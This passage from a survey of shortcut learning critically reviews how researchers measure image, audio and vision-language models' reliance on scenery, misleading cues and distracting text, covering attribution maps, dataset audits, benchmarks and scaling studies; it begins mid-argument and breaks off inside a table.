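Weighting the gaps for large and small cows by 0.2 and 0.8, the mix of sizes among the cows off the grass, gives an adjusted gap of 9 points. The other 15 points come from the difference in size. Equal weights would give 7.5 points, so a tester should report the weights along with the result. With only 20 large cows off the grass, the 90% figure has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and the 5-point gap for large cows could easily be chance.

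Stratification can adjust only for what somebody has recorded. If cows on beaches are also more often in shadow, the 9 points include the effect of the shadow. Stratification fails completely where a stratum has pictures from only one context. Some contexts also can't be separated from the object, as when dim light makes it harder to see. Sahoo and colleagues also sorted 17,775 photographs of everyday things into six contexts, including grass, water and dim light. When OpenAI's CLIP was allowed to abstain on about a fifth of the pictures, its error rate on the rest was 6.6% overall and 11.3% in the worst context. Users need to know about such a gap, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on the scenery, since the object itself may have been hard to see.

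For questions about whether an object is present, the balance of answers needs the same care. A model that says "yes" too readily will do worse on any test with more absent objects, whatever their surroundings. *CueDial*, a benchmark by Mohammad and Younis, therefore keeps half the right answers "yes" and half "no". It varies only d, the share of questions about absent objects that the scene suggests. The expected error is

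error = ½ × e(present) + ½ × e(unrelated) + d × [e(suggested) − e(unrelated)]

where each e is the model's error rate on that kind of question and d runs from 0 to ½. If a model's error rates are 10% for present objects, 4% for unrelated absent ones and 34% for suggested ones, its overall error is 7% when d is 0 and 22% when d is ½. Both figures are accurate, and a company could publish either one.

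The comparison assumes that the labels are equally reliable in each group, but they often aren't. Annotators overlook some objects, and the ones they miss are more likely to be objects that belong in the scene. Mohammad and Younis estimate that 7.5% of the labels were wrong for the misleading questions they drew from one photograph collection, compared with 1.1% for the ordinary ones. They used another AI model to check the questions that nearly every tested model got "wrong", and a person checked a sample of the results. Dropping the faulty questions lowered the average error on the misleading ones from 26.4% to 20.4%, so some of the apparent false alarms were correct reports of objects in the photographs.

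### Checking a claim about complex scenes

A claim that a model copes with complex scenes deserves more trust if:

- the plain and the crowded pictures show the same targets, or targets matched for size, number and visibility;
- some of the clutter suggests a particular wrong answer, because a model can ignore a plastic bag and still follow a misleading background;
- the testers ran a control with the same editing or the same amount of added material;
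- they asked about absent objects that suit the scene, and reported the false alarms;
- they gave results for each context, with the number of pictures and the weights behind any average;
- somebody checked the labels of the pictures that most models got wrong;
- the claim covers only the cues they tested. Across the 18 models that Mohammad and Younis compared, reliance on scenery was little guide to reliance on misleading text pasted into the picture.

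## Detecting reliance inside the model and in the training data

People who test for shortcuts by editing images have to choose what to edit. A tester who suspects the grass can replace it with sand, but few would think to erase a line of small print at the edge of a photograph. To find such unsuspected cues, researchers have looked for the parts of an input that influence a trained network's answers and for recorded details in the training data that predict the label.

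### How an attribution map works

An *attribution map* is a picture of which parts of an input contributed most to a model's output. A standard method for making one is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017. The last layers of a typical image network contain a stack of coarse grids called channels. Each channel responds to some kind of pattern, and A_k(i, j) is the response of channel k at position (i, j). To explain a score for "cow", Grad-CAM works as follows:

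1. For each channel, calculate how much the score would change if the channel's response rose slightly at each position, and average over the positions. This gives the channel a weight, a_k.
2. At each position, add up the weighted responses: M(i, j) = a₁ × A₁(i, j) + a₂ × A₂(i, j) + …
3. Set negative values to zero, because they count against "cow", and stretch the grid to the size of the picture.

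Here is an invented example with three channels and three positions.

| Position | Animal channel (weight 0.5) | Grass channel (weight 1) | Water channel (weight −1) | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pasture | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pond | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The model might still give the right answer from the cow alone, even though the map is brightest on the pasture and would make a viewer suspect a shortcut. The map is also imprecise about location, because in the last layers the response at each position depends on a large part of the picture. A bright spot on the cow can therefore come partly from the grass around it.

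Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, used Grad-CAM to look for single neurons that respond to a shortcut. In their skin lesion images, nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones had a coloured calibration patch beside them. For each neuron in the layer before the output, they measured what share of the brightest part of its Grad-CAM map fell on the patch. The neurons' averages ranged from 0 to 80%.

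Le and colleagues then disconnected the neurons that scored above 70%. Before this, a ResNet-18 recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% of those with a patch added. Afterwards, it recognised 59% and 40%, so the patch still lowered its recognition rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 20 before. Most of the reliance must have come from other neurons, and they found many that responded to the patch in some pictures and the lesion in others. Their measure also requires an outline of the patch, so it can't find cues that researchers don't already suspect.

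### The photographer's tag

A person can't examine thousands of maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) grouped them in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, makes a map for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and clusters those that look alike. A person then needs to inspect only a few examples from each cluster.

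They applied it to an older kind of image classifier that was good at recognising horses. In one cluster, the maps highlighted a photographer's tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer labelled the pictures "horse", and when they added it to a picture of a car, the label changed to "horse". These edits confirmed what the clusters had suggested, that the classifier was relying on the tag.

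The clustering worked partly because the tag made many maps look alike. A cue that appeared in a different place in each picture would be harder to find this way.

### Planted cues that explanations missed

The horse example showed that explanations could reveal an unsuspected shortcut, but not how often they would. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by adding artificial cues to training data, which gave them models that they knew relied on those cues. They then measured how well three types of explanation revealed the reliance to someone who did not know what the cue was:

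- Feature attribution, which includes maps like those from Grad-CAM.
- Concept activation, which tests whether a concept that the user supplies, such as "stripes", affects the model's answers.
- Training-point ranking, which lists the training examples that most influenced an answer.

None of the methods was effective at detecting an unknown cue, especially one that was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated reliance on a cue that the model did not use.

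Saliency maps and concept activation can both miss a model's reliance on background blur. A saliency map can highlight the background, but it looks much the same whether the model is using the blur or the scenery. Concept activation can test for blur only if someone thinks to supply blurred examples.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes that general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because the explanations for a model with a shortcut may differ measurably from those for a model without one, even if a person would not notice the difference. But testers don't usually have a shortcut-free model for comparison.

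Since then, some researchers have tried combining detectors. *ShortKit-ML* applies many of them to the lists of numbers that medical image networks produce for each picture. In a test of 12 detectors on artificial data, three raised alarms when there was no shortcut. Requiring at least seven to agree removed these false alarms but would have missed the weakest shortcut, which only five detected. Other researchers have changed the explanations, by measuring the effect of hiding whole regions or by describing the suspected cue in words.

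### Hiding one group of patches at a time

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, developed Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI) for CLIP and similar models that match pictures with text. These models compute a list of numbers for each small patch of a picture. CCI then takes four steps:

1. Group the patches with similar numbers, so that grass tends to end up in one group and fur in another. The examples in the paper use seven groups.
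2. Record the similarity s between the whole picture and a text such as "cow".
3. Prevent the model from attending to one group of patches in any layer, and record the new similarity s_k. Repeat for each group.
4. Divide each drop, s − s_k, by the sum of all the drops. The result is that group's share of the importance.

If s is 0.30, it might fall to 0.22 without the grass and to 0.26 without the cow, and not change when any other group is removed. The grass would then get two thirds of the importance and the cow one third.

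This avoids the problem Jain and colleagues found with blacked-out patches, because there are no black squares to skew the model's prediction. But hiding one group at a time can understate the model's reliance on cues that duplicate each other. If a fence or a trough alone would be enough for the model to predict a cow, hiding only one of them may change the prediction little.

To test the maps, Agarwal and colleagues gradually replaced the pixels marked as most important with noise, until they had altered about half of each picture. The faster accuracy falls, the better the map identifies the pixels the model relies on. On ImageNet, the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 0.18 with CCI, 0.25 with the next best method and 0.34 with Grad-CAM.

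### What caused CLIP's errors

They then used CCI to sort CLIP's errors by cause. Another program outlined the objects in each picture, and an error counted as background-driven if the map for CLIP's wrong answer matched the background better than the objects. One of their test sets was CounterAnimals, which has "easy" and "hard" sets of animal pictures. Its designers meant the hard set to show how much unusual backgrounds affect CLIP.

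CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but backgrounds caused only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors, so background-driven errors occurred on about 2.0% of the easy pictures and 3.4% of the hard ones. By this measure, backgrounds account for only 1.4 percentage points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. About 60% of the errors on CounterAnimals were confusions between categories that look alike.

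The result is a good reason not to attribute every drop in accuracy to the background. But the sorting rule can miss errors that the background did cause, as in this invented example of a jaguar in grassland.

| Region | Contribution to "jaguar" | Contribution to "cheetah" |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Grassland | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.23 | 0.24 |

CLIP answers "cheetah". The error doesn't count as background-driven, because 79% of the "cheetah" score comes from the animal. Yet the animal alone favours "jaguar", and the grassland changes the answer to "cheetah". CCI explains the score for one label, but the answer depends on the difference between two labels' scores. When two animals look alike, even a small contribution from the background can change the answer, so some of the 60% may be background-driven.

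### Locomotives on railway tracks

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark called COVAR to study the causes of errors separately. They took 50 pictures of each of 33 kinds of object and used an image editor to put the object in each picture on 20 backgrounds. They then made further versions of each picture, for example with the object smaller, upside down or seen from another angle, which brought the total to 396,000 pictures.

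The new backgrounds lowered the accuracy of one version of CLIP by an average of 24 points. Accuracy fell little or not at all on chimpanzees and warplanes, but it fell more than 50 points on slugs and on water ouzels, birds that live by streams. The editing itself may have caused some of the loss.

For that version of CLIP, shrinking the object and changing the viewpoint each reduced accuracy to about 25%, from 52% with the new backgrounds alone. Backgrounds accounted for 34% of the errors on shrunken objects, but 17% of the errors from new viewpoints. The odds rule predicts more reliance on context for small objects, but shrinking the object also leaves more background for a map to overlap with, which could inflate the 34%.

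They also listed the labels CLIP gave most often on each background, whatever the object. On railway tracks these were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". The desert list included "Arabian camel", and the swamp list included "bullfrog". In one picture with tracks, CLIP recognised an African elephant at its original size but labelled a smaller version of it "freight car", and the CCI map moved from the elephant to the background.

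These lists come from counting answers rather than from attribution maps, so anyone with a record of the backgrounds can make them. They are good for finding links that nobody had thought of, but a label can top a list without being common. Each of the 33 kinds of object makes up only 3% of the pictures on a background, so a perfect classifier would give each of their labels 3% of the time. Some of the "Arabian camel" answers on the desert background were correct. The "freight car" answers are stronger evidence of reliance on the background, because none of the 33 objects is a freight car.

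Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the lists that CLIP often relies more on context than on the object. This seems inconsistent with their estimate that backgrounds caused only about 16% of this model's errors on the new backgrounds, although the sorting rule may make that estimate too low.

### Describing the cue in words

CCI produces a separate map for each picture, and somebody still has to notice what the maps have in common. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automated much of that work for networks that classify sounds:

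1. Divide a recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, mask different combinations of them and record how the classifier's output changes. A second model uses these results to estimate the importance of each piece.
2. Silence everything except roughly the most important tenth of the recording.
3. Ask six audio-language models, which take sound and answer in text, to describe what remains.
4. For each of the six, have a text model reduce the descriptions of 30 recordings per class to five recurring concepts that distinguish the class from the others.
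5. Keep a concept if at least three of the six models produced it.

They tested this on five sounds that often occur with another sound. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings of the target sound with its companion, and another on recordings without the companion. The table shows how well the classifiers trained with the companion did when tested with and without it. The score is the average of the rate of correct answers on the target sound and the rate of correct rejections of other sounds.

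| Target and companion | With companion | Without companion | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

Bolaños and colleagues treat the first four as learned shortcuts because the drops were statistically significant. Their method clearly identified three of them but described the wind only as a continuous sound, so someone would have to listen to the recordings to recognize it.

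The size of a drop doesn't always accurately measure the shortcut, because the two tests use different recordings of the target. Even the classifier trained on birds without wind scored 8 points higher on the recordings with wind, so those birds may have been easier to recognise. For liquid, the corresponding classifier scored 82.9% on both sets of recordings, which makes the 27-point drop much better evidence of a shortcut.

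The method raised no false alarms for the six classifiers without a learned shortcut, but a method with a 39% false alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none in six tries. The result also depends on what counts as an alarm. For the classifier trained on applause without laughter, four of the six models reported a "beep" and only three reported applause. Bolaños and colleagues think the beeps were bits of music cut short by the masking. They count this case as a success because applause was on the list, but a tester who didn't know the answer would have had to investigate the beep.

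### Auditing the data before training

All these methods examine a network that somebody has already trained. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, developed G-AUDIT, which examines the data instead. Medical datasets often record attributes of each picture besides its label, such as the patient's age or the year. For each attribute A, G-AUDIT measures two things:

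- *Utility* is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about the label Y. It equals H(Y) − H(Y | A), where H is the uncertainty in bits.
- *Detectability* is how well a network can recover A from the picture.

An attribute is a likely shortcut if both measures are high. They resemble the predictivity and availability that Hermann and colleagues used. But detectability measures how well a network can extract an attribute when trained to do so, not how readily it would pick up the attribute while learning something else.

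Rulers in photographs of skin lesions are a known example of such a cue. Suppose half the lesions in a dataset are malignant, and a ruler appears in 80% of the malignant pictures and 20% of the benign ones. Before we look for a ruler, our uncertainty about whether a lesion is malignant is 1 bit. Afterwards, the chance of malignancy is 80% if there is a ruler and 20% if there isn't. The uncertainty is then 0.72 bits, so the ruler's utility is 0.28 bits. If the shares were 60% and 40%, its utility would be only 0.03 bits.

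Detectability is harder to measure, because a network might predict that a ruler is present by detecting a malignant lesion rather than the ruler itself. So when the disease affects how the image looks, G-AUDIT trains separate networks for each diagnosis.

*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, shows why this is necessary. The researchers made up an attribute that appeared in none of the pictures and assigned it more often to malignant lesions. Networks could predict the attribute well above chance, but their predictions carried no information about it once the researchers accounted for the diagnosis.

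They also planted real changes in the pictures, trained classifiers, and then reversed the link between the change and the diagnosis. Performance dropped more for changes with higher utility and, among changes with the same utility, for those that were more detectable. The method failed to detect 4 of the 36 combinations tested, but all four used very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the classifiers. This is good evidence that the two measures predict reliance, at least for planted cues.

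Pavlak and colleagues applied the method to the existing attributes of HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion pictures from two sites. They ranked the source of the picture as the greatest concern, followed by the patient's skin type and then rulers.

Drenkow and colleagues audited a larger collection with 25,331 pictures, ISIC 2019, with these results:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
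| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three seem irrelevant to cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic a picture came from. The networks could still recover the original height and width after the researchers resized every picture to the same size, so something else in the pictures must differ, perhaps their sharpness.

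To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an obvious mark with about the same utility as these attributes, trained a classifier, and then reversed the mark's link with the diagnosis. The area under the curve fell by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and real correlations rarely reverse completely.

High scores don't prove that a cue is spurious. Age has some utility here but is also a real risk factor for skin cancer, so somebody with medical knowledge has to judge each attribute. The audit can also rank only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues say it would have found shortcuts that researchers had discovered by inspection, such as chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs, but that would require a record of which X-rays showed a drain.

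Sometimes the relevant information is that a value is missing. In an audit of intensive-care data, many of the most detectable attributes were of this kind, such as the absence of a temperature reading.

### What each method needs and can miss

| Method | Needed beforehand | What it can miss | Use or opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attribution maps | The network and someone to interpret the maps | Cues without a clear location, such as blur | Suggests use, sometimes wrongly |
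| Clustered maps | Maps for many pictures of a class | Rare cues, or cues that change position | Suggests use |
| CCI | A model like CLIP; object outlines to sort errors | Duplicate cues, and small influences that decide close calls | Shows use of a region for one label's score |
| Audio method | Access to the classifier's outputs; recordings of each class | Sounds that the language models can't name, or that several classes share | Shows use of parts of a recording, but the description may be wrong |
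| G-AUDIT | Labels and a record of each attribute | Anything unrecorded | Shows opportunity only |

Clustered maps and the audio method come closest to finding unsuspected cues, because neither needs a list of candidate cues. But a person still has to recognise that the result is a shortcut. Changing the cue in the input is the best check on whether the network depends on it. G-AUDIT does need a list, but a hospital can run it before training a model, and the results apply to every model it later trains on the same data for the same task.

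All five methods would probably miss faint patterns like those in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Nobody records these patterns, their position in the image can vary, and a person looking at the right region would see nothing unusual.

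## Whether larger pretrained models still rely on context

Many of the networks described so far learned one task from one collection of pictures. Developers now usually start from a *pretrained* model, which has already learned from a much larger and more varied collection, often pictures and captions from the web. Some researchers expect such broad data to remove most accidental correlations, because the web has pictures of cows on beaches, in kitchens and in cartoons. Others expect web data to contain correlations of its own, which are harder to find because nobody can inspect billions of pictures.

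The earlier example of memorised exceptions shows how more data could help even if the correlation stays the same. That model relied mostly on context because it had only five exceptions in 100 pictures to memorise. With 1,000 pictures in the same proportions, it would have 50. By the same calculation, the target's share of the margin would rise from 0.24 to 0.68 and context's would fall from 0.76 to 0.32, so the model would classify new exceptions correctly. But if each picture also had ten times as many small details for the model to memorise, the shares would return to 0.24 and 0.76. Real networks may not behave like this, but the example is a good reason to consider data size and model size separately.

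*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, often appear in characteristic settings. It argues that large VLMs may therefore rely on the background even when the object is absent or hard to see.

### Objects on less and less suitable backgrounds

Bersch and colleagues found that all 35 models they tested lost accuracy as backgrounds became less related to the object. They measured relatedness using the last layer of image classifiers, which has a list of weights for each class. The lists for similar classes point in similar directions. They averaged these similarities over ten classifiers and used them to rank classes for each background. For a background that had originally shown a jacamar, a tropical bird, they ranked the other ImageNet classes from most to least similar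 to a jacamar. They then pasted objects from the whole range of ranks onto 260 backgrounds, which gave 953,862 pictures.

Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 percentage points between the 25 closest ranks and the 25 furthest. Part of the drop came from the objects, since some cut-outs are hard to recognise against any background. After Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the position, size and general difficulty of each object and background, the drop was 9.9 points.

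Whether the decline is steady also depends on how distance is measured. Ranking classes by the similarity of their names instead made average accuracy fall at first and then rise above its starting level. The steady decline is therefore tied to how similar classes look to classifiers, which is different from how often an object appears in a place.

BEiT and ConvNeXt models were best at guessing the missing object from the background alone, with the correct class among their top five guesses up to about 40% of the time. CLIP and the older convolutional networks did worse. BEiT models learn partly by predicting hidden patches of a picture from the visible ones, which may teach them which things usually appear together, but the experiments did not test this explanation. CLIP's low score is weak evidence that it ignores backgrounds, because it was also much less accurate than the others on the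 pasted objects, and its accuracy fell with distance too.

In a side analysis that used distances taken from other classifiers, a small vision transformer lost 14.2 points, the base version 8.8 and the large version 9.4. The loss was therefore smaller in the base model than in the small one, but it did not shrink further in the large one. A base model that divided pictures into coarser patches lost 14.0 points, so patch size may matter as much as the number of parameters.

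The base model also made some errors even when many individual patches pointed to the right object. The right class was among its top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule for choosing between the top two answers raised accuracy by 5.7 points, though Bersch and colleagues chose the rule using the same pictures they tested it on.

Of the 35 models, 34 were image classifiers and one was an early CLIP model. The study doesn't cover vision-language models that answer questions, the kind most people now use.

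### Bigger models and bigger datasets

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 public models that match pictures with text, without training them further for the tests. The models ranged from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and had learned from 13 million to 12.8 billion pictures.

One test was the celebrity hair-colour task, with gender as the spurious cue. The other was UrbanCars, a set of artificial pictures in which the model must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. The two cues in UrbanCars are the city or country background and a second object beside the car, such as a traffic light or a cow.

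The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, hair colour | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were usually better at ordinary recognition, but size barely predicted performance when two cues could mislead them. The results within UrbanCars suggest why. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 where both cues agreed with the right answer and 0.16 where both conflicted with it. For training-data size, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models are better at exploiting context. The data-size figures don't prove that more data narrowed the accuracy gap between the groups, because a correlation doesn't measure how many points a model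 gains.

They also compared models that differed only in size. Increasing the size raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average and lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 4.2 points. But that drop averages 12 gains and 13 losses, some of them very large. In one family, worst-group accuracy went from 78.4% to 38.4% and then to 73.6% as the models grew. I read this as showing no consistent effect of size rather than a harmful one.

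Such swings may have causes other than context. A model that predicts "country" too often will do badly on some group of city cars regardless of the background. The wording of the labels also matters. With a different set of text prompts, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful selection of training pictures. Models trained on one curated dataset of about two billion pictures averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the gap to curation alone, but two other datasets in their results show no such gap. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B, which are the same scale, both averaged 62.0% on the worst group, although the filtered data gave much higher ImageNet accuracy (77.3%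 compared with 54.0%). Neither comparison isolates the effect of curation, because the datasets in each pair were used to train different kinds of model.

### Photographs with misleading appearances

*Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on MSIBench, a benchmark of 904 real photographs in which one thing looks like another. In one photograph, the milk in a full mug looks like the base of an upturned mug. A model asked to put a straw in the mug planned to turn it over first.

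They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in 27 configurations. These are some of the results at the models' default settings.

| Model | True-or-false questions | Open questions | Planning actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 85.5% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.3% | 69.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 50.5% | 43.9% |
| Average of open models | 54.5% | 48.4% | 29.1% |

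GPT-5.5 did hardly better than chance on the true-or-false questions, since guessing would get half of them right. The paper's "below 63%" accuracy is an average over the closed models, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored far higher. Another Gemini model drafted the questions and judged the longer answers, which might have favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash, although people checked the questions.

MSIBench only partly tests reliance on context. Some of its pictures are misleading because of an odd camera angle or an unclear outline, and would be difficult even for a model that did not use context. Yang, Xiong and colleagues attribute about 46% of Grok 4.1 Fast's errors to missed or misread details, 34% to prior expectations and 21% to a wrong reconstruction of the scene. Only the errors from prior expectations closely resemble a shortcut. In one such case, a model mistook a shadow on a hippo for black straps,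 apparently because of a prior expectation that a zoo animal would wear a harness.

GPT-5.5's score on open questions rose from 50.5% to 71.2% when it was prompted to inspect the details, relate the objects to each other and only then answer. So it could get more information from these photographs than its default answers suggested.

### Questions that GPT-4o got wrong

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for natural cases of misleading context by starting from a model's mistakes:

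1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious cue might explain, and people accepted 194 of them. For example, an umbrella might make a model answer "rainy" when the sun is visible.
3. For each question, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The right answer was the same in all of them.
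4. They kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue.

This left 124 questions, each with its original picture and ten artificial ones that include the cue. The last check is fairly lenient. A model with a 50% chance of being right on every picture, with or without the cue, would still pass about 13% of the time, and at least one of three such models would pass about 35% of the time. So some of the 124 cues may have little effect, though people had already judged them plausible.

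The best of the 15 models tested on the original pictures was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, which scored 35.0%. Random guessing would get 40.7%, and GPT-4o got 17.3%. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the questions came from GPT-4o's errors, and any model that makes similar mistakes will do badly on them. On the artificial pictures, which have simpler scenes, o4-mini did best with 50.5%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, all 15 models scored between 68% and 85%.

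The newest models in the study were o3 and o4-mini, from spring 2025, so its scores don't cover the generation in MSIBench.

Yang, Lee and colleagues also tried to remove this reliance by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on some of the cues. They then tested it on cues that were not in the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | Original pictures, new cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
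| Original pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Artificial pictures with the cue | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Artificial pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

They conclude that models can learn, as a general skill, not to be distracted by a dominant cue. They take the 14-point loss on ordinary questions as a sign that some of the models' usual performance depends on shortcuts.

These results could also come from a new shortcut. In every artificial picture used for training, the cue suggested the wrong answer, so a model could learn to avoid the obvious answer. This would help on new questions of the same kind but hurt on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the fine-tuned model on pictures where the cue suggests the right answer, such as an umbrella in real rain, would help tell the two explanations apart.

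The test is also small. It uses a fifth of the 124 questions, or about 25, so each question is worth about 4 points, and the gain from 35.2% to 45.6% is fewer than three questions on average. The gain to 78.4% is much harder to dismiss, but it came from training on ten times as many pictures per cue, so the amount of training may explain part of the advantage over training on the original pictures.

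Warning the models about spurious features also helped. GPT-4o's score rose from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original pictures and fell by only about 2 points on ordinary questions.

### Steady but wrong

In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 21 vision-language models, including GPT-4o and the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They changed the position, size, angle and surroundings of objects, and asked the models what the objects were. They concluded that the models tend to infer objects from context instead of perceiving them.

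Fan and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from text in images. They replaced some letters with wrong characters and blurred the result. When asked which words were in an image showing "pub:l:c priva7e", a model answered "public private". Readers often want misprints corrected, but the correction was a wrong answer to this question. Fan and colleagues report that language models without vision were more accurate on the same task, so they attribute the errors to the way vision-language models connect images to language.

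They also found that larger models in a family were steadier when an object's surroundings changed. This is weak evidence that larger models rely less on context, because a model can be steady and still inaccurate. On objects with varied surroundings, Phi-3 Vision had a robustness score of 100 and an accuracy of 1.8%. Part of the score measures how little accuracy varies between conditions, and the accuracy of a model that is nearly always wrong can't vary much. Llama 3.2's robustness rose from 93.0 to 98.5 between its 11-billion and 90-billion-parameter versions, while its accuracy went from 6.5% to 7.1%.

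When Fan and colleagues added more varied data to a general training set, robustness improved only slightly. They argue that the design of the models is at fault, but they also say that there was probably too little extra data to cover all the variations, so broad data might still work on a larger scale.

### Distracting text

Language models can also rely on the wrong part of an input. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that models often judged that one sentence followed from another merely because the two used the same words. For example, models inferred "the doctor paid the actor" from "the doctor was paid by the actor". Shi and colleagues (2023) found that language models of the time made many more mistakes on school maths problems when irrelevant sentences were added.

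Later models largely pass that second test. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that recent *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, stay accurate on it even when they reason for longer. They therefore wrote new questions. One begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends "Calculate how many fruits you have". Up to five distractors, such as statements about probabilities, appear in between, but the answer is always 2.

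With little or no reasoning, the models were nearly always right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when the distractors were code. DeepSeek R1 did worse on the probability version. With five distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 had steadier accuracy. In their written reasoning, the models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors, trying to use everything in the prompt.

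In another version, the question resembled a famous puzzle. For example, it might give the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then ask how many rooms there are. Models tended to recognise the puzzle and work on its usual solution. Extra distractors often raised accuracy here, especially for o3. Gema and colleagues think this is because the distractors made the puzzle, which was a misleading cue, harder to recognise.

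In a third task, the models used real data on students' habits to predict their grades. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but weaker predictors. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

The newest models in these experiments date from 2025. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated part of the analysis on other tasks. Without distractors, longer reasoning helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others. With misleading distractors, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy for every model tested on every benchmark. That comparison sorted five answers to each question by length, so it can't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A model that has already made a mistake may write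 more. Gema and colleagues also set the amount of reasoning themselves in some experiments, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy still fell as reasoning increased.

Longer reasoning and larger models both use more computing power, but their effects can differ. Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did little harm on older tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones.

Sentence form is a subtler cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) concerns spurious correlations between grammatical patterns and subject areas in language models. If most training questions with a certain word order are about geography, a model might treat any question in that order as a geography question, whatever its words mean. Broad data would not necessarily remove this link, because people write about different subjects in different ways. Few testers would think to look for it.

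### Higher accuracy and a smaller gap

A larger model can be more accurate in unusual contexts without depending less on context. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90% in usual contexts and from 50% to 60% in unusual ones, the gap between them is still 30 points. The two sides of this debate often cite different measures, one the accuracy in unusual contexts and the other the gap.

We can calculate both from some of the published scores. The first three rows of the table use SpuriVerse and compare scores on ordinary questions with scores on artificial pictures that contain a misleading cue. The last two use open questions from MSIBench, asked alone or after a description of the misleading appearance. Each cell gives the smaller model first.

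| Models | Ordinary or plain | With misleading cue | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11B and 90B | 73.2%, 79.4% | 29.9%, 36.7% | 43.3, 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 32B | 77.9%, 80.7% | 41.6%, 45.0% | 36.3, 35.8 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 75.6%, 82.2% | 24.0%, 47.2% | 51.6, 35.0 |
| InternVL3.5, 2B and 38B | 36.5%, 53.5% | 26.2%, 45.6% | 10.3, 8.0 |
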